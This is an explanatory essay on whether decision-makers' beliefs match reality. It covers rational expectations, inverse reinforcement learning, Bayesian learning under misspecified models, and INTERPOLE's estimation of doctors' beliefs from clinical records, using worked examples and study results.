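A more basic objection is that Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the records with the median of many people's guesses. In a reply that reused the title *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) argued that a crowd could be accurate even if its members knew very little. Suppose each person remembers only two relatives' life spans and answers with the shortest one that is still possible. Asked about a 50-year-old, someone whose relatives died at 70 and 89 says 70, and someone whose relatives died at 40 and 84 says 84. Neither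 knows how life spans are distributed, but their relatives are a sample of the population, so the guesses of a large crowd will reflect the distribution. This model reproduced the original results at least as well as the Bayesian one.

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) tested this idea by asking 35 people 20 linked questions about each quantity. After each answer, the computer picked the next starting value at random between zero and that answer. If someone guessed that a man would live to 80, the next question might be about a man aged 33. The effect of the original question soon wears off, and the answers of someone who reasons by Bayes' rule come to reflect what she already believed about life spans. But someone who remembers only deaths at 70 and 89 will sooner or later say 70. After that, every man she is asked about will be 70 or younger, so she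 will keep saying 70.

The Bayesian model fitted people's answers better for four of the six quantities that the researchers could check, and the two-memory model fitted slightly better for poems and life spans. The study makes it hard to believe that people rely on just two examples. It is weaker evidence that any one person's beliefs match the records, because this comparison pooled everyone's last ten answers, and even the pooled answers were somewhat off for several quantities.

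Familiarity does not guarantee accuracy either. In the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus route*, Lewandowsky describes a later experiment by Rachel Stephens and colleagues. Australians overestimated the number of stops on Beijing's bus routes, while Chinese participants, who knew the buses, underestimated it. Australians also underestimated the number of stops on routes in their own city. Stephens and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to recall a number they have never had reason to count.

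### Working back to what someone wants

Computer scientists use the assumption to infer what agents value. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program searches for a reward function that would make an agent's observed actions sensible. Engineers can then use this reward function to train a robot or recommend routes to drivers. In one early application, mentioned in Rawat and Rust's survey, Brian Ziebart and colleagues learned the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

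The widely used method that Ziebart and colleagues developed works roughly as follows:

1. Guess a reward function, such as how much a driver dislikes distance, delays and hills.
2. Work out how a driver with those values would choose at each point.
3. Calculate how often such a driver would end up in each situation.
4. Compare the result with the real journeys, adjust the reward and repeat.

The second and third steps both use transition probabilities. In the second step they represent what the driver expects to happen, and in the third they represent what does happen. Kwon and colleagues would use θ in the second step and φ in the third. The classic method uses the true probabilities in both.

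Suppose a driver can cross a bridge in 20 minutes or take a 25-minute detour. The bridge is closed one day in a hundred, and a closure adds 40 minutes to her trip. The bridge route therefore takes 20.4 minutes on average. But she thinks the bridge is closed one day in five, which would make the average 28 minutes, so she takes the detour. A researcher who uses the true closure rate will conclude that she dislikes the bridge enough to spend at least 4.6 extra minutes avoiding it.

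Newer "model-free" methods do not require the researcher to know the transition probabilities, because they learn from records of what the agent did and what happened next. They still assume that the agent knows the true environment, since they use what actually happened in place of what the agent expected. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction, in which each reader's choice to continue depends on what she expects from the next episode. The researchers did not have to specify those expectations, because the method used what the next episodes turned out to contain. A reader who stopped because she wrongly expected a dull episode would still look like someone who didn't enjoy good ones.

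### Facts about agents or help for researchers?

Researchers can count films and road closures, but they cannot look up what someone believes. This is a sensible reason to begin with the environment, but it doesn't show that agents know the environment, since it would apply even if everyone were badly misinformed. The environment is also not always easier to measure than beliefs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not calculate correct answers for time spent on hold because experts disagreed about how waiting times are distributed, but they learned what students believed about pharaohs by asking them. Beliefs are also easier to infer when the agent's goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study that estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming, reasonably, that they want to win the game.

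Assuming true beliefs is also attractive because it leaves the researcher with fewer quantities to adjust. In a problem with ten states and three actions, even perfect records of the agent's choices provide only 20 independent numbers, two for each state, because the probabilities of the three actions add up to one. Describing the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to would take 270. Rational expectations let the researcher set all 270 from data about the environment, which is why Rawat and Rust call them a "strong identifying assumption". Muth also valued having one principle for every market, which economists could modify to study particular mistakes. For example, he worked out what happens to prices when firms pay too much attention to recent news.

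Researchers assume this mainly for convenience, though the assumption can sometimes produce evidence about agents. The students' guesses about films could easily have missed the calculated answers, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no way to adjust the calculation to hide a failure. The match is therefore some evidence that the students' beliefs were accurate, at least as a group. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the students wanted to guess well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is still free to vary, so a wrong assumption about beliefs can lead to a wrong reward instead of a poor fit, as it did for the driver and her bridge. In the standard model that Rawat and Rust describe, a researcher can reproduce any pattern of choices exactly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent chooses it. This works whatever the researcher assumes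 about beliefs, so a good fit alone can't show that the agent's beliefs are true. Critics similarly complain that subjective models can explain anything if researchers are free to choose the beliefs.

The remaining argument is that agents' predictable errors tend not to last. Muth pointed out that if economists could forecast prices much better than firms do, they could make money by speculating, running a firm or selling their forecasts. In the pig market, anyone who saw the pattern could raise more pigs when everyone else was cutting back, and if enough people did, the pattern would disappear. Sargent adds that people who have to forecast the same price repeatedly tend to correct avoidable errors.

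This supports the assumption as a fact, but only for some agents. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, objected that whether competition drives out badly informed producers depends on how costly and difficult it is to form rational expectations. A few well-informed traders might also correct a price while most farmers remain mistaken, which would justify the assumption in a theory of prices but not in a theory of how farmers behave. Natural selection could similarly make perception accurate, but it favours creatures whose behaviour succeeds, and behaviour can succeed even when it rests on errors that cancel out.

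The doctor who trusts her test too much faces little of this pressure. Nobody can make money by betting against her, and she may never hear what happened to the sick patients she sent home.

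## Does experience bring an agent's model into line with the truth?

The doctor who trusts her test too much could still find out that she is wrong if the hospital began to tell her which patients turned out to be sick. She is 99% sure that 20% of sick patients test negative, and allows a 1% chance that the figure is 40%. A negative result from a sick patient is twice as likely if the figure is 40%, so each one doubles the odds that it is. A positive result is three-quarters as likely (60% against 80%), so each one cuts those odds by a quarter. If 40 of the next 100 sick patients test negative, she will end up more than 99% sure of the correct figure, 40%.

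Sargent's defence of rational expectations, that people who keep forecasting the same thing correct their errors, relies on this kind of learning. The doctor learns the true figure because she gave it some chance from the start and saw results that distinguish it from the false one. If either condition were missing, she could stay wrong however much experience she gained.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

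Statisticians had long known that a Bayesian whose model includes the truth will normally converge on it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens to one whose model leaves the truth out, which economists now call a misspecified model. He found that belief concentrates on whichever possibility comes closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P gives the true probabilities and Q the probabilities under some hypothesis, the divergence is

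D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

For each outcome x, the ratio is the true probability of x divided by its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, with each outcome weighted by its true probability. It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose someone watches a fair coin but thinks that its chance of landing heads must be either 0.3 or 0.6. The two divergences are:

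- for 0.3: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087
- for 0.6: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

Her belief therefore settles on 0.6. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7, so a head and a tail together raise them by a factor of 8/7. If she starts out undecided, her belief develops like this:

| Tosses, half of them heads | Probability she gives to 0.6 |
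|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 50 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

She becomes almost certain of something false, and further tosses only make her more certain.

The closest hypothesis by this measure can differ from the numerically nearest one. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time and she allows only 1% or 20%, she will settle on 20%, although 1% is numerically nearer. The divergence is 0.037 for 20% and 0.144 for 1%, because heads come up far more often than they would at 1%.

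Berk also showed that belief may never settle. Suppose she considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the fair coin's chance of heads, which are equally close to the truth. If she watches for long enough, she will repeatedly become 99% sure of 0.6, when heads are ahead by twelve, and 99% sure of 0.4, when tails are. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that belief gathers around the closest possibilities in much richer models too, so the problem isn't limited to people who consider only two hypotheses.

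A real person might notice that something was wrong. If the chance of heads were 0.6, she should see about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, give or take about 15, but she sees about 500. Updating by Bayes' rule would not lead her to reject her model, because the rule only compares the hypotheses she started with. To learn the truth, she has to think of a new model.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe agents who can revise their causal models when something unexpected happens. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the snakes to disappear, but local people breed them for the money, some of the snakes escape, and the number of cobras rises. The increase is impossible under the governor's causal model, so he abandons it for one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

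In their framework, however, an agent gives up a model only after seeing something that has zero probability under that model. The person watching the coin never sees such a thing, since any sequence of heads and tails is possible at 0.6. People may well abandon a model that predicts badly sooner than this. That would help with the coin, but some false models predict the agent's own experience very well.

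### Evidence that the agent never sees

The driver who overestimates how often the bridge is closed always takes the detour. Her belief about the detour is correct, but she never sees how often the bridge is open, so her belief about the bridge goes untested.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this kind of situation a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. An agent is in one if:

1. her action is the best available, given her beliefs; and
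2. her beliefs correctly predict the consequences of the actions she actually takes.

An agent can be completely wrong about actions she never takes. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that otherwise the sun will not rise. The sun rises every day, just as they expect. Skipping the ritual once would show them their mistake, but they are so certain that they see no point in trying.

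Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combine this idea with Berk's. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's action is again the best available given her beliefs. But her beliefs need not predict its consequences correctly. They only have to come as close as her model allows, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each action weighted by how often she takes it. In symbols, if σ(a) is how often she takes action a, she believes only in hypotheses θ that minimise

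K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) D(Pₐ‖Qₐ,θ)

where Pₐ gives the true probabilities of what follows action a, and Qₐ,θ the probabilities under θ. An action she never takes has a weight of zero, so what would really have followed it has no influence on her belief.

If the agent's model includes the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. If her evidence also fits only one account of what each action would lead to, her beliefs must be correct. The doctor met both conditions when the hospital gave her the results.

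Trying every action does not help if the model leaves out the truth. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance. The performances are independent of each other and of the instructor's comments, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one. The instructor doesn't know about this effect, called regression to the mean, and thinks her comments cause the changes. If she criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, criticism will seem to improve the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise will seem to worsen it by as much.

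She will then want to criticise more. Suppose she starts to praise only performances at least one standard deviation above average. Performance then falls even further after praise, and the apparent advantage of criticism over praise grows from 1.6 standard deviations to 1.8. She does not criticise everything because criticising very good work would damage her reputation. She is wrong about the effects of both praise and criticism, even though she has seen the results of each many times.

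Some false models do no harm. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker's tax rate rises with her income, but she thinks each extra pound is taxed at the same rate. If she takes this to be the average rate she pays, she underestimates the tax on extra income and works more than is best for her. But if she fits a straight line to her tax bills without assuming that zero income means zero tax, the slope in this example matches the true expected rate on an extra pound, and she works the amount that is best for her. An objective model would then predict her effort correctly but misdescribe her beliefs.

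Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent with two options, left and right, each of which pays off half the time. But she is sure that one pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, and doesn't know which is which. Whichever she chooses pays off only half the time, which gradually convinces her that the other is the better one. She switches, and the same thing happens again. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a 2017 result that a patient agent's beliefs may fail to converge even when those of an agent who cares only about the present would. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the Berk-Nash framework to AI systems that learn from a mistaken model of, for example, human preferences.

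### An overconfident manager

A false belief that an agent never questions can also distort her other beliefs. If the hospital tells the doctor nothing, she may still notice that 60% of her patients' first tests are negative, rather than the 50% she expected. If she is certain about the test but less sure how common the disease is, she can explain this by wrongly supposing that two-thirds of her patients are healthy instead of half.

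Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show how much worse this becomes when the agent acts on the second mistake. In a version of their main example, a manager's average output is

a + b − (e − b)²

where a is his ability, b is a condition he can't observe, such as the demand for his product, and e is his effort. The best effort equals b, since more would be wasted and less would miss some of the demand. Suppose that a and b are both really 1, but the manager is certain that his ability is 1.2. He begins with the right idea about b and sets his effort at 1.

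His output averages 2, but he expected 2.2. He won't question his ability, so he concludes that demand is weaker than he thought. Let d be the amount by which he underestimates b. If his effort stays at 1, his belief settles when the output he expects equals the output he gets:

1.2 + (1 − d) − d² = 2, so d + d² = 0.2 and d ≈ 0.17

This mistake does him no harm, because an effort of 1 is still the best choice. But a manager who thinks that b is 0.83 will reduce his effort to 0.83. His output falls, and since he believes he is now making the right effort, he takes the fall as further evidence of weak demand. The table shows what happens if he changes his effort only after his belief has settled.

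| Effort | Average output | Value of b that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.83 | 1.97 | 0.77 |
| 0.77 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.94 | 0.74 |

The process stops when his effort matches his belief and his output matches his expectation. With an effort of 1 − d, he expects 1.2 + (1 − d), because he sees no mismatch between effort and demand. He actually gets 2 − d². Setting these equal gives

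d − d² = 0.2, so d = (1 − √0.2)/2 ≈ 0.28

The freedom to act on what he learned has increased his error from 0.17 to 0.28. (The equation has another solution, 0.72, but beliefs move away from it. Above 0.72 his output keeps disappointing him and his estimate of b falls without limit, which Heidhues and colleagues rule out by assuming a gentler penalty for the wrong effort.)

At this point he expects an output of 1.92 and gets 1.92. However much data he collects, the test that would have exposed the false belief about the coin detects no error here.

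Higher stakes make the error larger. If the penalty for the wrong effort is a fifth greater, the condition becomes d − 1.2d² = 0.2, and he underestimates b by 0.33. Heidhues and colleagues prove more generally that the larger the penalty for choosing the wrong action, the further the overconfident agent ends up from the right one. Large penalties for mistakes therefore don't guarantee that people will form accurate beliefs.

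A manager who underrates his ability by 0.2 is better off. He overestimates b by 0.28 if his effort stays at 1, but by only 0.17 if he adjusts his effort to his belief, because the losses from working too hard make him less optimistic. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the theory. Letting biased participants gather new information did not help and sometimes did harm.

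All of this assumes that the manager refuses to reconsider his ability. Heidhues and colleagues defend the assumption by citing psychologists' findings that people are very reluctant to lower their opinions of themselves. Recent work suggests that the assumption isn't necessary.

### Missing the truth with a correct model

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study an agent who considers every possibility, including the true one, and updates exactly by Bayes' rule. In their main example, a firm's sales are

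y = α + βx + random noise

where x is how far the firm shifts its effort towards an advertising campaign. It knows neither α, its sales without the shift, nor β, the effect of the campaign. The shift costs x²/2, so the best choice of x equals β, and a firm that cares only about current profit sets x to its best estimate of β.

Suppose α and β are both 1, but the firm's best estimates are 1.25 and 0.5. It chooses x = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Average sales are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, as it expected. The firm thinks it has a strong product and weak advertising, and it would have to run a different campaign to discover its mistake.

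Because the firm is not certain of its estimates, random ups and downs in sales shift its estimate of β, which slightly changes its next campaign. The firm learns about the true effect of its campaigns by comparing them, but how much it learns about β from each one depends on the square of the difference between that campaign and the average of earlier ones. As its campaigns become more alike, it learns less from each, so its estimate moves less and the next campaign is more similar still. Kaji and colleagues prove that the total information remains finite and that, for almost every true value of α and β, the firm's estimate of β settles on a wrong number, as a firm that understood its own decision rule would know in advance.

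A firm that plans ahead has a reason to experiment. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that experimenting doesn't solve the problem unless the firm is infinitely patient. As the firm becomes surer of its estimates, the value of another experiment becomes too small to justify enough variation in its choices. In simulations with a true β of 1, firms that started with an estimate of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53 after 1,000 periods, and those that started at 1.5 had a median of 1.36. Their initial beliefs were not especially firm, since the truth was only one standard deviation from their starting estimates. But they were impatient, valuing each period's profit at only 60% of the previous period's.

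The theorem does not establish how large the error will be. If it were tiny, assuming that the firm knew the true β would do little harm. The firm also never becomes certain about β, whereas the person watching the coin becomes certain of a falsehood. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that outside information could change the result. A firm might well learn the truth if it could study its competitors' campaigns or had to vary its own for some unrelated reason.

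When several explanations fit an agent's evidence equally well, she may still come to believe one over the others. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, imagines a worker whose career has stalled. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she may have some ability that her circumstances exactly cancel out. In Jin's basic example, the first explanation requires one quantity to have an exact value and the second requires two. Many more combinations of ability and circumstances therefore nearly match the first explanation, and Bayes' rule increasingly favours it as evidence accumulates. When the amount of evidence quadruples, the odds in its favour roughly double.

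She will come to blame herself even if the second explanation is true. Jin notes that such cases are rare, in that the worker's own prior gives them zero probability. The result also requires a smooth prior, one that doesn't single out any exact combination. It mainly helps narrow down the false beliefs an agent might hold in a self-confirming equilibrium, which otherwise allows any belief about actions she doesn't take.

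### Which agents does learning protect?

Learning remains a good argument for the true-model assumption in some settings. Pig farmers see the market price however many pigs they raise, and no single farmer's decision changes it much. Their choices therefore don't hide the evidence they need, and a farmer who considers the right kind of pattern can find it. But the beliefs of the driver, the manager and the advertiser affect what they see, so years of experience are not enough to justify the assumption for them.

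It is often safe to make the weaker assumption that experienced agents know roughly what follows from the things they usually do. The driver knows how long her detour takes, and the manager correctly predicts his output. But a choice also depends on what the agent expects from the alternatives. A researcher who assumes that the driver has true beliefs about both routes will be right about the detour but wrong about the bridge. He would do better to check first whether she has crossed the bridge often enough to know how rarely it closes.

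## How can beliefs be estimated without assuming that they are accurate?

Hospital records contain the test results a doctor saw and what she did next, but not how sure she was. In 2021 Hüyük and colleagues published INTERPOLE, a method that estimates her beliefs from such records. The researcher has to list the states she has in mind, such as healthy and sick, and assume that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, but doesn't need to know the test's real error rates or run experiments on her.

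### When she acts and how she updates

INTERPOLE describes a decision-maker by her decision dynamics and her decision boundaries. The dynamics are her own transition probabilities T, observation probabilities O and starting belief, which determine how her belief changes after each result. The boundaries divide the possible beliefs into regions, each with its own most likely action. The doctor's threshold for clearing a patient is one such boundary.

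To place the boundaries, the method assigns each action a a point μ(a) in the space of beliefs. The closer the doctor's belief b is to that point, the more likely she is to take the action:

P(a | b) = exp(−k |b − μ(a)|²) / Σₐ′ exp(−k |b − μ(a′)|²)

Here |b − μ(a)| is the distance between the belief and the point, and k determines how strictly she keeps to her boundaries. If k is zero she chooses at random, and if k is very large she always takes the action with the nearest point. The boundary between two actions lies halfway between their points. In their simulations, Hüyük and colleagues set k to 10 and put "test again" at 50% and "clear" at 130%. Nobody can be 130% sure, but that point only serves to place the boundary at 90%. If the coordinates of each point add up to one, a doctor who is 85% sure clears about one patient in six, and one who is 95% sure clears about five in six.

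The formula contains no reward. Methods that infer a reward function usually have to find the best plan for every candidate function, and planning in a POMDP is slow. INTERPOLE avoids this because the boundaries describe what the doctor does at each level of belief, whether or not that is the best choice. It can therefore describe people who choose badly, but a researcher who wants to know what the doctor values has to infer it from her threshold.

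### Fitting both parts together

INTERPOLE looks for the values that make the whole record as probable as possible. For a patient whose doctor took actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and observed results o₁, o₂ and so on, that probability is

Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ) × Πₜ P(oₜ | aₜ, bₜ)

The action term, on the left, measures how well the model explains what the doctor did. The results term, on the right, measures how well her model of the environment predicts what she saw. Each of its factors is the denominator in the belief-update formula. Both terms depend on her T, O and starting belief, because these determine her belief bₜ at every step.

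The search is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting models with hidden quantities:

1. Start with arbitrary values for the doctor's probabilities and for the points μ(a).
2. Use these values to work out how likely each patient was to be in each state at each step.
3. Recalculate the doctor's beliefs, and adjust all the values slightly in the direction that makes the records more probable.
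4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

An alternative is to estimate the environment first, by choosing O to predict the test results, and then keep O fixed while fitting the boundaries to the doctor's actions. With this method, her actions cannot affect the estimate of what she believes about the test.

### A simulated doctor who trusts her test too much

The main evaluation of INTERPOLE used the simulation behind the example of the doctor and her imperfect test. INTERPOLE correctly put her threshold at about 90%, whereas estimating the environment first gave about 70%.

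The test's real error rates explain the 70%. In the simulation, the test came back negative for 60% of healthy patients and 40% of sick ones, but the doctor thought that it did so for only 20% of sick ones. She therefore believed that each negative result tripled the odds that a patient was healthy, so two negatives took her from 50% to exactly 90%. With the real error rates, each negative multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and two negatives give 69%. The rival method found the point at which she starts to clear patients, but reported the belief she should have had at that point instead of the one she had.

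The doctor's decisions about patients with mixed results can reveal the mistake. Under the real error rates, a positive result exactly cancels a negative one. But the doctor believes that a positive result only halves the odds that a patient is healthy, and so gives more weight to a negative result.

| Results so far | Correct probability of health | The doctor's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 negative | 69% | 90% |
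| 3 negative, 1 positive | 69% | 93% |
| 4 negative, 2 positive | 69% | 95% |

She is more willing to clear the patients further down the table, though she would treat all three alike if her beliefs were correct. No threshold based on the correct probabilities can account for this, but INTERPOLE can by changing its estimate of what she believes about the test.

Hüyük and colleagues compared five methods on 1,000 simulated patients. They measured the error in beliefs as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the doctor's true and estimated beliefs, added up over each patient's tests. They measured the error in policy similarly, using her probabilities of taking each action. Both errors are given in thousandths, and lower numbers are better.

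| Method | Error in beliefs | Error in policy | Error in stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that imitates her actions | none estimated | 191.8 | 2.22 |
| Environment first, then boundaries | 83.2 | 125.4 | 3.80 |
| Environment first, then rewards | 83.2 | 144.0 | 3.46 |
| Environment and rewards together | 84.9 | 62.8 | 3.12 |
| INTERPOLE | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |

INTERPOLE recovered the doctor's beliefs far better than its rivals. But it was hardly better than the neural network at predicting when she would stop testing, since the difference of 0.08 is small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.5 in each figure. Someone who only wanted to predict her stopping times could have used the network, which does not model beliefs.

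INTERPOLE also did better when the doctor knew the real error rates. In that simulation, with 100 patients, its error in beliefs was 0.6, against 42.7 for the methods that estimated the environment first. Those methods correctly assumed that her beliefs matched the environment, but they had only those patients' results to estimate it from. INTERPOLE could also learn about the error rates from the doctor's decisions, which were based on the real rates.

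### Brain scans for Alzheimer's disease

Hüyük and colleagues ran a test on real decisions, using records of 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research study with visits every six months. The states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and the decision was whether to order an MRI scan. Every visit produced a rating of the patient's symptoms, and a scan added the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Removing incomplete records left 1,626 patients, typically with three visits each.

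They scored each method on how well it predicted the scans. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen visit with a scan than to one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve is also higher when a method picks out the visits with scans, but guessing scores the share of visits that had one.

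| Method | Brier score | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that imitates actions | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Environment first, then boundaries | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Environment first, then rewards | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Environment and rewards together | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

INTERPOLE did about as well as the network, so describing the doctors in terms of beliefs sacrificed little or no accuracy. But none of the methods predicted the scans well. An area of 0.60 under the ROC curve is closer to guessing than to perfect prediction, so much of the doctors' behaviour remains unexplained.

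Hüyük and colleagues used the fitted model to look for late diagnoses. They counted a diagnosis as late if a doctor ordered no scan when the model predicted that one was likely, and a later scan then made the doctor at least 90% sure. This happened to 6.5% of all patients and 9.3% of those over 75. In one case, the doctor could have known about the impairment a year earlier. These diagnoses were late relative to the doctors' own typical practice, since the method uses no information about what would have been best.

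They also estimated that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary. They counted a scan as unnecessary only if no possible result would have changed the doctor's belief much, so a scan that barely changed the belief could still be necessary. For one patient, whose symptom ratings suggested impairment, later scans had little effect on the doctor's belief, but the model implied that different results could have moved it sharply towards mild cognitive impairment. They couldn't have made this calculation with the neural network, which doesn't represent beliefs.

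Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China to find out whether doctors could make sense of such a model. All nine preferred a diagram of changing beliefs to a list of measurements and decisions, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a table of rewards. These preferences show which displays the clinicians found clearer, not whether what the displays expressed was true. The clinicians had to choose the display that best expressed a particular hypothesis, that a patient's impairment became apparent only after the first scan. One chose the diagram of beliefs but said the hypothesis was false.

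*POETREE* (2022) describes a rival method that represents the same doctors with decision trees, which lead from observations to actions without using beliefs. In its survey, all five clinicians preferred the trees to INTERPOLE's boundaries.

### The pull towards the real environment

The results term in INTERPOLE's likelihood pulls the estimate towards accurate beliefs, even though the method is supposed to allow false ones. The environment produces the test results, so the values of O that predict them best are the real error rates. The simulated doctor expects 40% of her patients' first tests to be negative, but about 50% are. After 1,000 patients, these first results alone favour the real error rates over hers by about 700 million to one. Her actions favour her mistaken figure and evidently outweighed the results in this simulation, but they might not for a doctor who chose more erratically.

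Collecting more data would not solve this, because each new patient adds test results as well as actions. INTERPOLE uses one O to describe both the doctor's beliefs about the test and the test's real error rates. If the two differ, its model leaves out the truth, just as the model of the person watching the fair coin did. By Berk's result, we should expect its estimate to settle on a compromise between them. Consistent with this, the error in the estimated beliefs was larger for the mistaken doctor with 1,000 patients than for the accurate one with 100, although the two simulations also differed in other ways.

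*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives a more general reason not to expect one model to describe both the environment and the agent's behaviour. A model of the environment predicts what an agent will observe, given its actions, while a model of the agent predicts its actions, given what it observes. These models can have quite different structures. In one example, a finite model is enough for the agent, but the environment requires an infinite one.

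Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the strength of the pull adjustable. Their agent can see the state of the world but may be wrong about how it changes. They choose its reward and its model of the environment to maximise the average of

log P(action) + λ log P(next state)

λ represents how accurate the researcher thinks the agent's model is, before seeing the agent's behaviour. INTERPOLE's likelihood gives the two parts equal weight, which corresponds to λ = 1. On this interpretation, INTERPOLE allows the doctor's beliefs to be inaccurate but assumes that they are probably accurate.

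Choosing a tiny λ creates another problem, because the method can then explain an agent's choices partly by false optimism about where they lead. Wei and colleagues tested their method on an expert who walked from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner and could not move diagonally. With λ = 0.001, the fitted model of the expert's beliefs included many diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, these impossible moves were rarer and the estimated reward was more concentrated near the real goal. An action can look attractive because it leads somewhere valuable or because the agent wrongly thinks it does, and a strong assumption of accuracy rules out many explanations of the second kind. Wei and colleagues wanted policies that would perform well in the real environment, so accuracy suited their purpose, but they left open which assumptions would suit biased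 people.

In a laboratory, Kwon and colleagues' separate parameters for the world (φ) and the agent (θ) avoid the pull toward accurate beliefs, because the observations affect the estimate of θ only through the agent's actions. A researcher could do the same with hospital records by leaving out the results term, but would then have to estimate the doctor's beliefs from her actions alone.

### How much did the tests prove?

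The simulated doctor was an easy test for INTERPOLE because she updated by Bayes' rule and chose her actions by the formula that the method fits. Hüyük and colleagues also gave the method the transition probabilities, her starting belief and k. They supplied the starting belief because they had found that different error rates could offset a different starting belief. For example, a doctor who starts 75% sure that a patient is healthy, and whose odds that the patient is healthy rise by a factor of about 1.7 with each negative result, also reaches 90% after two negatives.

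The simulation therefore shows that INTERPOLE can recover a doctor's mistaken belief about an error rate when her reasoning is otherwise correct. A real doctor might count the same result twice, or update her belief only half as much as she should. INTERPOLE has no separate quantity for faulty updating, so it would have to represent these errors as mistaken probabilities.

The researcher must also choose the right states. Hüyük and colleagues argue that this is reasonable, because they want the states a doctor reasons with, not the full complexity of the disease, and the medical literature usually makes those states clear. Two of the clinicians in their survey disagreed about the scans. One pointed out that normal cognitive function, mild impairment and dementia are just "stations on a spectrum". The other said that MRI is not accurate enough to diagnose early dementia, and that guidelines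 recommend it to rule out other causes of impairment, such as those that need surgery.

If the second clinician is right, the doctors often ordered scans to answer a question that the three states don't cover. A scan that rules out a tumour can be valuable even if it doesn't help distinguish mild impairment from dementia. The estimate that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary would then be of little use in judging whether the doctors ordered too many. The study also scheduled scans as part of its protocol, so some of the recorded decisions may not reflect a doctor's beliefs about the patient.

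Nobody recorded what the real doctors believed, so the evidence that INTERPOLE recovers false beliefs comes only from simulated doctors. For the real patients, the researchers could check only its predictions of scans, and the neural network predicted those about as well. INTERPOLE's account of the real doctors therefore remains a hypothesis, which the researchers could test by asking doctors, at the time of each decision, how likely they think each diagnosis is.

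### Setting a standard and measuring departures from it

INTERPOLE estimates what a doctor believes, but not whether she leans towards optimism or is reluctant to change her mind. In 2021, Jarrett and colleagues proposed a broader approach called inverse decision modelling. The researcher fixes some of the quantities that could affect the agent's behaviour, as a standard, and infers the rest. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes accurate beliefs and nearly perfect choices, and infers the reward. A researcher could instead fix the reward, using agreed penalties for tests and wrong diagnoses, and estimate how far the doctor falls short of the best way to pursue it.

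Some such standard is necessary, because behaviour alone can't determine everything at once. The example that Jarrett and colleagues developed, inverse bounded rational control, can fix the reward and infer three other quantities:

- **Flexibility (1/α)** is how readily the agent departs from its default behaviour to get something better. The probability of each action is proportional to its default probability times exp(value/α). Suppose two actions have equal defaults and one is worth a point more than the other. The agent takes the better one 88% of the time if α is 0.5, but only 52% of the time if α is 10.
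- **Optimism (1/β)** is how far the agent favours models of the environment in which it would do well. It gives each model a weight proportional to the model's neutral probability times exp(value/β), where the value is what the agent could expect if that model were true. A negative β gives a pessimist.
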